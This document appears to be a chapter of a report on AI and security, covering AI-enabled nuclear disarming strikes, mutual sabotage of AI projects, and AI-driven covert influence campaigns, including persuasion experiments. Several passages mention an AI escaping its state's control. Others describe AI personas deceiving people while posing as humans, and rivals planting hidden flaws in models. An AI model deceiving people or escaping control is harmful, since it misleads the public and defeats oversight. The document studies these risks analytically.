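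## Disarming a nuclear rival or sabotaging its AI programme

The threat of nuclear retaliation is the main reason the largest powers do not attack one another. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. When two rivals both have this capability, whichever attacks first would be destroyed in return.

AI might open the way to two attacks that would upset this balance. In a disarming strike, a state would destroy or block all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. In AI sabotage, a state would wreck a rival's AI programme before it gave the rival the ability to carry out a disarming strike or some other means of domination.

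### What a second strike protects

Nuclear weapons let weak states resist much stronger ones. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but this gives the United States little leverage on the matters Russia cares about most. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of North Korea and still can't make North Korea do much. Following Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis, Winter-Levy explains that in a dispute between nuclear states, the one willing to run the higher risk of war usually wins.

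Suppose A and B are in a crisis over a region that is worth 5 to A and 10 to B, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. A prefers to stand firm only while the risk of war is below 5%, and B only while it is below 10%. If the risk keeps rising, A gives way first.

Now suppose AI would help A find and destroy most of B's missiles, which would cut A's loss in a nuclear war to 20. A will stand firm up to a 25% risk of war, so B gives way first. A wins the region without firing anything, even though it could not have disarmed B completely.

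Strategists disagree about whether such a partial capability is worth having. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think it is nearly worthless, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. The American government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, a view known as damage limitation. In the example, the answer depends on whether A's leaders really see the smaller war as a loss of 20 rather than 100, which no technology can determine.

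A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no rival could resist a state that used it. The main reason to doubt that AI could give any state such a lead is that nuclear rivals have secure second strikes, meaning they could still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

### The proposed routes around it

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who works with Winter-Levy, told 80,000 Hours that a state could undermine a rival's second strike by destroying the weapons, disabling the networks that carry the order to use them, or shooting down whatever the rival launches. The difficulty depends on the rival, because an attacker has to defeat everything that rival has at about the same time. The United States has silo-based missiles, submarines and bombers, Britain has only submarines, and Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks.

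By contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes have been out of reach because they cost too much, not because they are physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

#### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks nearly all electromagnetic radiation, so radar is of little use against submerged submarines and navies mostly listen for them instead. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea distorts it. Submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with one another, and they are getting quieter while shipping makes the oceans noisier.

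AI could help find submarines by combining many faint signals, such as sonar recordings, the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull and the slight wake left on the surface. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to look for wakes, and laser satellites that could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. He accepts that both would give only momentary positions, and that underwater drones would have to track the submarines continuously.

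Watching the open ocean would take about 95,000 drones if submarines could be anywhere in 30 million square miles and each drone could hear one within 10 miles. Most existing drones have short endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away. Waiting outside a rival's ports and following each submarine as it left would take fewer drones. The United States did something similar during parts of the Cold War, when Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. But Russia and China can protect the waters near their own coasts, and a defender can confuse listeners by playing recorded submarine noise underwater.

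Missing even one submarine could be fatal for the attacker, since a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

Pruet and colleagues describe a scenario in which such estimates would fail. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before, so that ten years bring a century of ordinary progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one's first patrol, sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level once expected by the time that submarine retired.

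This scenario is a supposition rather than a forecast, and equipment based on a century of research would still take time to deploy. A laboratory might take a year to discover a new way to detect submarines, and a navy might still need ten more to install it across an ocean. A defender with similar AI would also develop better decoys and quieter machinery. The scenario is most worrying when only one side speeds up its research, because the other can't quickly replace submarines that it built to last for decades.

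#### Tracking mobile missiles

Missile trucks survive by hiding in tunnels, under bridges and under netting, and by moving at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding them than to finding submarines, because the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China's public parades of its launchers provide pictures for training an image-recognition system.

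The main gain would be speed, because the area a truck could be in grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. Suppose a truck travels at 60 kilometres an hour and a warhead arrives half an hour after the sighting. The truck could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was seen. If each warhead destroys trucks within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 100 warheads to cover the area. If the delay falls to ten minutes, the attacker needs about 11. Roads and terrain would lower both figures.

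By the same arithmetic, a truck that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large, so the attacker needs about 44 warheads instead of 11. The defender can also cover roads with netting, build decoys or, in a war, shoot at satellites. With three decoys for every real launcher, a force of 300 launchers presents 1,200 targets. A state that is far behind in AI can still do most of this. Lalwani also mentions an argument by Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, that AI could improve military deception and so offset better surveillance.

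Some of these measures bring dangers of their own. Trucks that carry nuclear missiles at high speed have more accidents, for example.

#### Disabling command systems

An attacker might try to block the launch order instead of attacking the weapons. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including early-warning satellites, radars, airborne command posts and communication links. Physically attacking all of them would be very hard, since some bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

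Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to help disarm a nuclear rival, and the hardest to assess. An intrusion could blind early-warning systems or delay orders while missiles were on their way. But the hackers would need access long before the attack, and if the rival discovered them, it might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. The hackers also couldn't rehearse on the real network, only on a model of it, which would be only as accurate as their knowledge of a very secret system.

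Even complete success might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister to open if they judge that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, and it may contain an order to fire. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed the national leadership. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes such systems as insurance against this kind of attack, and quotes two American analysts who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response based on AI. Such automation becomes more attractive as rivals get better at attacking command networks, but a faulty system could launch when nobody has attacked.

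#### Missile defence

A defence against Russia's or China's missiles would have to detect the launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads within about half an hour. AI could improve the tracking and sorting. But the sorting software needs realistic data about the rival's decoys, and the rival can distort that data by staging misleading tests. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

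Cost is central to Pimpale's argument. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for far less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the cost advantage.

That would be a hundredfold fall, and Pimpale's evidence suggests a smaller one. In the accounts of two rocket launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration make up between 50% and 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale argues that they could, citing a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost over $100,000 but contains a few thousand dollars' worth of parts, and most of the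 difference pays for engineering and testing. But even a tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and decoys would give the advantage back to the attacker.

Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a state from delivering a nuclear bomb by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a claimed range of thousands of miles. A state could also smuggle a bomb into its rival's territory in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia.

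#### Small robots that block launchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that superintelligent AI could find a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and use billions of tiny drones to disable them. LawAI discusses this claim in a commentary and is unsure whether he is right. In one version of the idea, the drones set off small explosions that jam the launch mechanisms long enough for other weapons to arrive.

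Such a robot would only have to keep a silo's door shut, which takes much less explosive than breaking the silo open. But it would have to reach the door. Silos stand deep inside guarded territory, and insect-sized robots can now fly for only seconds or minutes. They couldn't reach a submerged submarine. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubts that robots could jam everything, and writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that dozens of warheads might still work and that the victim would probably launch them.

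### How reliable the strike would have to be

Even an attacker that rarely misses is unlikely to destroy every target when there are many. Suppose a rival has 300 launchers and the attacker destroys each with probability 0.99, independently of the others. On average 3 launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, and the chance that at least 3 survive is about 58%.

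To have a 95% chance that no launcher survives, the attacker must destroy each one with a probability of 0.95<sup>1/300</sup>, or about 0.9998. That means missing only about one launcher in 5,800, compared with one in 100 before. A leader might well demand at least a 95% chance. If the harm from retaliation would be 19 times the benefit of a successful strike, the strike is worth attempting only when the chance of no retaliation is above 95%.

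Missile defence would help the attacker considerably if it worked. If each launcher holds a single warhead and interceptors stop nine in ten of the surviving warheads, the attacker's chance of suffering no hit rises from 5% to about 74%.

In reality, the outcomes for different launchers are correlated, because some failures, such as a software error or a wrong assumption about how the rival's decoys work, affect every target at once. This makes destroying every launcher more likely than the independent calculation implies. Suppose the attack has a 99% chance of working perfectly and otherwise fails completely. Each launcher still has a 99% chance of being hit and the average number of survivors is still 3, but the chance that none survives is now 99% instead of 5%. In the remaining 1% of cases, all 300 launchers survive.

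Early warning makes a disarming strike harder. If the rival detects the attack and fires before the warheads land, many of the warheads hit empty launchers. If the rival has a 20% chance of doing so, the attacker's chance of destroying the whole arsenal falls from 5% to about 4%, and even a perfect weapon could not raise it above 80%. AI that made early-warning systems less likely to miss a real attack would therefore strengthen deterrence. But attackers can shorten the warning time. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low path can travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

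The attacker also doesn't know its own success rate. Suppose its advisers are 80% sure that each launcher will be hit with probability 0.9998, but see a 20% chance that the rival has countermeasures that cut this to 0.9. The overall chance of destroying every launcher is then 76%, and if the countermeasures exist, about 30 launchers will survive. Nobody can test a strike on all of a rival's submarines and trucks at once, as they could test an ordinary weapon, so a president would have to trust the AI's assessment that it had found them all.

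### What fear of a disarming strike does

Winter-Levy and Pimpale disagree mainly about whether defenders can keep up, and less about physics. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. If states adapt more slowly, there is a period in which an attack might succeed.

Pimpale replies that the lagging state may see the danger but be unable to afford a response, because AI lowers only its rival's costs. This argument is serious where the two sides' costs are already close, but weaker where countermeasures are cheap. If a fake missile truck costs $100,000 and the attacker spends $10 million on each target, a tenfold fall in the attacker's costs still leaves it spending $1 million to hit a fake.

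Some preparations would also be easy to see. Thousands of satellites and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would take years to build, which would give a rival time to respond. Software that reads existing satellite pictures much better would show no outward sign. It could therefore make a rival temporarily vulnerable to a disarming strike without the rival knowing, though a rival that doesn't know about the software can't be coerced by it.

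A state able to disarm its rival in a first strike might decide not to. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public wouldn't accept it. Pimpale thinks the taboo against such a strike could weaken, because very accurate missiles can carry much smaller warheads. He estimates that a strike would kill tens of thousands of people, compared with tens of millions in Cold War plans. A rival can't safely assume either that the taboo will hold or that it will weaken.

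States can also hurt themselves by guarding against a strike that was never possible. They may build more weapons, let junior officers launch them, or plan to fire as soon as sensors report an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that beliefs about technical progress affect how much risk states will take when they add AI to their nuclear forces.

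This has happened before with a much cruder system, a Soviet computer program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop Again* links biased assessments of this kind to a 1983 scare, when Soviet leaders raised the readiness of their nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that fears its rival's future AI might attack the project before it is finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence around this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that if one state tries to become the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals will sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether that state kept control of the AI or lost it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,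 or MAIM.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two deter in different ways. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack after it has happened, so it can deter even if it achieves nothing else. Sabotage has to succeed before the harm occurs, so it is closer to deterrence by denial. The state building the AI holds back because it expects to lose its investment.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. On this view, states will be tempted to sabotage each other whatever anyone recommends, so the practical task is to make that situation stable. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest agreeing in advance on how sabotage would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

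Delaney had earlier been among the sceptics, as co-author of *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. His later analysis restates the theory as three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

1. China expects to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. (0.7)
2. If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months. (0.6)
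3. If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. (0.6)

The numbers are Delaney's personal estimates. Each is conditional on the earlier premises holding, so multiplying them gives the chance that all three hold, about 25%. The result is sensitive to small changes. Raising each estimate by 0.1 gives 39%, and lowering each by 0.1 gives 15%.

The same numbers imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. This is the most dangerous outcome, and it is two thirds as likely as the one in which deterrence works. Both figures assume that the United States would back down only after an attack. If American leaders expected an attack and slowed down first, China would not need to carry it out.

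#### Would China expect to be disempowered?

The best reason to doubt the first premise is China's nuclear arsenal. If China's submarines and mobile missiles can survive any attack that superintelligence makes possible, the United States can't dictate to China even with a large lead in everything else. James Fearon takes this view in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear state, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

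The reply is that China has to judge an AI that doesn't exist yet. AI systems that improve their own successors might turn a small lead into a large one, and then invent weapons that nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. An AI that escaped American control could also threaten China, and the threat of nuclear retaliation might not deter it.

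The first premise depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, so China might not feel threatened in time. American politicians may be changing that. President Trump has said publicly that whoever wins AI wins, which is close to telling China that the first premise is true.

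#### Would China attack?

China could start with hacking and go on to covert sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut a data centre's cables. Delaney's list then escalates to assassinations of researchers, conventional missile strikes and nuclear weapons. The likelihood falls steeply as the measures become more severe, and the weaker ones may not be enough. If each successful intrusion set American projects back two weeks and the delays simply added up, China would need 13 intrusions to cause six months' delay, and defenders would learn from each one.

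A common objection is that China wouldn't know when to act. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the red lines for AI development are unclear and that rivals can't monitor them. A nuclear attack is a single event, whereas a company can add computing power a little at a time. Suppose China would suffer 20 units of harm from launching an attack, and 1 unit from each of 30 small US advances. No single advance would justify an attack, although together they would do China 30 units of harm.

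Delaney answers that vague threats can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which drone flight would make a NATO country open fire, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO countries never opened fire. In the example, if each of the 30 American steps carries a 5% risk of a Chinese attack, the chance of completing them all without an attack is about 21%. The attacks can also show which steps China won't tolerate, since China would start with mild attacks and leave time to negotiate.

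This reply works only if China can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, a difficulty raised in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Suppose that one in 20 large American projects is a real bid for superintelligence, and that Chinese intelligence raises an alarm for 90% of the real bids and 10% of the other projects. If China attacked after every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit ordinary projects, and American companies would have less reason to avoid pursuing superintelligence.

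The other main objection is fear of escalation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. If China's spies can steal the leading models, China can stay close behind and may not need to attack.

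#### Would the United States back down?

The United States might carry on if it could protect its computing by putting data centres underground or spreading training across many sites, so that no single attack did much damage. One objection is that most computing now sits in large, visible buildings, and moving it would be expensive and take years, during which China could catch up. China could also plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so. The claim alone might stop the American military from trusting its own AI, much as suspicion of American chips has made China wary of buying them.

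*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile attack and would be dangerously unstable. Delaney says that anyone who wants MAIM to work should oppose the highest level of security for AI companies, so that rivals can monitor their projects and disable them without bombs. But weaker security would also make the models easier to steal.

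American leaders might also refuse to give in because it would look weak, or because they thought China was bluffing. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. Delaney replies that the American public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. He adds that a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. The two governments could then present the result as a mutual slowdown, so neither would have to admit to backing down.

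### How secure retaliation weakens the motive for sabotage

The first premise connects the two attacks. A state that expects to still be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack loses much less when a rival gets ahead in AI, so it has less to gain from stopping that rival.

Suppose B will lose 40 if A completes its project. B can hack the project, which loses B 2 whether or not it works and stops the project with probability 0.6, or 0.05 if A has hardened its computers. B can also fire missiles, which stop the project with probability 0.9 but carry a 0.3 probability of a war in which B loses 100. If B is instead sure its nuclear weapons will survive anything A's AI can do, it loses only 10 if A succeeds. The table gives B's expected loss in each case.

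| | Do nothing | Hack | Fire missiles | B's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B fears disempowerment, A's computers are exposed** | 40 | 18 | 34 | Hack |
| **B fears disempowerment, A's computers are hardened** | 40 | 40 | 34 | Fire missiles |
| **B trusts its deterrent, A's computers are exposed** | 10 | 6 | 31 | Hack |
| **B trusts its deterrent, A's computers are hardened** | 10 | 11.5 | 31 | Do nothing |

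Hardening an AI project drives a frightened rival from hacking to missiles, as *Against racing to AGI* warns, but persuades a secure rival to leave the project alone. A leader that wants to protect its data centres therefore has an interest in its rival's submarines staying hidden. If A starts to track B's submarines, B may move from the last row of the table to the second, which would make A's data centres a target.

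B can also protect itself with netting, decoys and a few more submarines, which may cost less than a sabotage campaign and don't risk a war. If such measures reassured China enough to lower Delaney's first estimate from 0.7 to 0.3, and the other two stayed the same, the chance that all three premises hold would fall from 25% to about 11%.

Some motive for sabotage would remain, which is why B still loses 10 in the example. Nuclear retaliation can't deter an AI that nobody controls. Winter-Levy also accepts that AI might allow new forms of pressure that bypass nuclear weapons, although sanctions, hacking and propaganda have a poor record of coercing nuclear states so far.

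The greatest danger comes when B thinks it will soon lose its second strike but hasn't lost it yet. Pimpale observes that sabotage works only if it comes early, because once the lead is large enough, the leader will already have trained the systems it needs. At this stage B also has the weapons that would make A hesitate to retaliate for the sabotage. B therefore has reason to act while it is unsure whether the threat is real. It faces the commitment problem of a declining state, and it also can't see how fast it is declining.

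## Large-scale covert influence

Covert influence is an attempt to change beliefs or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Like other forms of influence, it works on what people want, believe or expect, whereas sabotage and disarming strikes change what a rival can do. Its target may be an electorate, an online community or a single official, and governments use it on their own citizens as well as abroad.

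Influence is covert when its sponsor is hidden, even though the message may be true. Hackers who steal real documents and publish them under a false name, for example, are running a covert campaign. A candidate's advert is open persuasion, even if AI made the pictures. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) reports that researchers counted 220 AI-made adverts worth more than $137 million before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Many didn't disclose the use of AI, but American campaign adverts normally have to name who paid for them. Propaganda from a state broadcaster is also open, because the broadcaster uses its own name. Bribery and blackmail are different from covert influence because they change what a person gains or loses by acting, and needn't change any belief.

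A single campaign can combine these types. In 2024 Russia secretly funnelled money to prominent right-leaning American influencers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Russia was paying the influencers as a way to influence their audiences covertly.

A campaign can also work without changing anyone's view of an issue. In Myerson's game of friendly and aggressive players, player 1 does better by being friendly only if it thinks the chance that its opponent is aggressive is below one third. Someone who fills a forum with fake hostile accounts might push that estimate above one third. Player 1 would then turn aggressive, even though its preferences haven't changed.

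### From AI-written posts to swarms

People use the phrase "AI swarm" for very different operations. In the simplest, people use a model to write or translate messages, then post them as they did before. In a network of centrally managed personas, each fake account has its own name and character, but people still decide what the accounts promote. An actual AI swarm consists of many AI-run personas that persist, coordinate and adapt to pursue one operator's goal.

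*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in January 2026, gives the fullest description of swarms. A swarm's AI personas would remember earlier conversations, vary their tone while pursuing a shared aim, adjust to people's reactions in real time, and work across platforms with little supervision. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated slogans, whereas a swarm could join a community, argue with its members for months, and test many versions of a message to see which one spreads.

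In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) say there is no clear evidence yet that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They say a swarm can have each defining property to a greater or lesser degree, and they consider swarms that revise their own intermediate goals speculative. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, trusted accounts and judgement while AI supplies volume and translation. Real supporters might pick from AI-written messages and post them under their own names, which would make a centrally run campaign look like a popular movement.

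In April 2025, Anthropic described a case that falls between managed personas and a swarm. A commercial operator used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote posts and decided when each persona should like, share or comment, but people set the aims. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, and none of their posts went viral.

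### The links between a message and a decision

To change a decision, a campaign has to reach people, get them to believe the source, and change their minds in a way that lasts until the decision and affects what they do. The best experiments cover the middle steps. Researchers know much less about whether a hidden campaign can get people's attention or change what they do when the stakes are high.

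#### Reach

In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts aimed at American voters. One per cent of users saw 70% of its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think the cost and slowness of human staff limited the operation, and that AI could remove those limits. But making posts cheaper to produce doesn't by itself bring them readers, because who sees a post depends on users' choices and the platform's ranking software.

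Filippo Menczer's group at Indiana University simulated how fake accounts using different tactics affect the spread of posts through a real network of followers (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024, *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*). Infiltration, in which real users come to follow the fake accounts, did the most to make low-quality posts go viral. Flooding the network with appealing posts added to the harm, while targeting only influential users reduced the harm. This suggests that a swarm able to win followers would be more dangerous than one that just posts more. The simulation can't show how many people would follow a fake account, or whether they would believe it.

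#### Being believed

An operator hides because people discount what they hear from a source they distrust, and a persona that passes for a neighbour avoids this. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased.

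The closest thing to a field test took place on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post more than 1,700 comments there, some with invented life stories, without telling anyone. In a draft paper, they claimed that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. They decided not to publish after the forum's moderators and users protested, so no journal reviewed the result. The forum's users were also looking for counterarguments, which few voters do.

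#### Changing minds

AI is very persuasive in conversations that people agree to have. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest test, published in Science in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They assigned 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and compared their opinions afterwards with those of a control group. The strongest standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

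Tailoring the argument to the listener, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points. Supplying factual claims and evidence helped much more, whether or not the claims were true. The researchers estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would shift opinion by about 16 points, and that roughly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. An actor doesn't need its own frontier laboratory to build a persuasive system. The researchers made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o by having a second model pick the best of 12 draft replies each time.

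Chatbots change views of candidates less. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature the same month, ran experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the chatbot moved their preference by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and puts the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

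*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and people over 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions on British policy by about 13 points. Random members of the public managed 4.7, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite competitive debaters 8.3, despite cash prizes of up to £1,000. After the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, they reached 9.7.

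The AI led because it wrote so much more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and people rated it as more human-like. An AI covertly posing as a person has to write like one, so it would lose this advantage. But it would still argue as well as a champion debater, in thousands of conversations at once.

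The table shows how far each experiment was from covert influence. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the Nature experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. The Science paper describes its participants as discussing politics with AI, which suggests they knew too.

| Experiment | Who took part | Did they know it was an AI? | Shift straight afterwards | How much remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
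| **Policy issues, Britain (Science)** | Paid adults | Apparently | Up to about 12 points for standard models | 36–42% after a month |
| **Candidates, United States (Nature)** | Online participants | Yes | 2–3 points | About a third after a month |
| **AI against experts, Britain** | Paid adults | Nobody told them | About 13 points | 14% after a median of ten months |
| **Change My View, Reddit** | Unpaid forum users | Nobody told them | Not measured on a scale | Not measured |

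#### Lasting and acting on it

Most of the persuasive effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. With the one-month results, this suggests that the effect drops steeply at first, then a small part of it lasts for many months. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would rebuild the effect, as a swarm that stayed in a community for years would try to do.

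There is less evidence on behaviour. In the same project, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. However, people give away a pound more readily than they change their political allegiance. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

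### From a million messages to votes

The American experiment by Lin and colleagues allows a rough estimate of votes. After talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, the share of people who said they would vote for Harris was 2.13 percentage points higher than before. Suppose an operator sends messages to a million voters a month before an election, and 1% of them hold a full conversation with one of its personas. That 1% is a guess. If a third of the effect survives until election day, and people vote as they said they would, the operator gains

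1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.0213 × ⅓ ≈ 71 votes.

| Change to the estimate | Votes gained |
|---|---|
| **None** | 71 |
| **The conversation shifts 5% of people, as a pro-Carney chatbot did in Canada** | 167 |
| **Nothing fades before the election** | 213 |
| **10% of people hold the conversation** | 710 |
| **Everyone does, as in a paid experiment** | 7,100 |

Getting people to listen would make the most difference. It could multiply the result a hundredfold, while a more persuasive model might double or triple it and perfect memory would triple it. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. On the first row's assumptions, an operator would have to message about 7.6 million people to gain that many votes, more than the roughly 6 million who voted there. With a 10% response rate, it would need to message about 760,000.

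AI removes the limit on labour. One person would need more than 2,300 hours to hold 10,000 conversations of 14 minutes each, the median length in the 2026 experiments on policy. An operator using AI avoids that work but still needs 10,000 people who want to talk about politics with a stranger.

When only a few people make a decision, as on a committee, one member's vote can change the outcome, so an operator could spend months on a single persona that befriends an adviser.

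### What operators did in 2025 and 2026

Some operators seem interested in this kind of targeting. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University released internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describing a system that follows political debate online, profiles individuals and sends them tailored messages through realistic fake accounts. The documents mention work on Hong Kong and Taiwan, and profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. GoLaxy denied building such a network or working on elections. The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to sell, but they don't establish that it ran a campaign against Americans or that its system changed anyone's mind.

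AI laboratories can see part of what operators do with their models, but they can't monitor operators who run freely available models on their own computers. According to DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used it to mass-produce articles. In both cases, Claude sped up ordinary office work. Schroeder and colleagues cite an earlier state-backed campaign whose output rose after the operators adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

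#### The American midterms

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, a recently created X account with few followers posted two fake videos that accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers attributed the videos to a Russian operation they call Storm-1516. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that fifteen suspected bots shared the post at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, which reached roughly 857,000 views within a day.

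AI probably made the videos, but they reached their audience through the large accounts, one of which had advertised for paid partnerships. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign propaganda at Clemson University, says Russia increasingly pays influencers because they know what their followers want to hear. View counts also overstate how many people the videos reached, since one person can account for several views, and people who watch the videos may not believe them.

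Accounts linked to Russia posted AI-made videos disguised as reports from CNN, the BBC and the New York Times, and Meta found a small Iranian network on Facebook and Instagram, according to Zerkalo.az's *Кремлевские "тролли" готовят новую попытку повлиять на выборы в США 2026 года*.

Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring, examined about 274,000 posts on six races and judged that one in nine came from fake or coordinated accounts. But UA.News' *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states* reports that real users got 99.8% of the views on X. If both figures describe the same posts, a fake post got about one sixtieth as many views as a genuine one. Cyabra did not establish who ran the accounts, though real people operated some of them by hand. There was no evidence that the accounts changed any votes.

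### Influence through the assistants people consult

An operator with no audience can try to reach people through an assistant they already use. According to a survey that The Standard cites, one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election information in an AI search summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source on the election.

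#### Planted falsehoods

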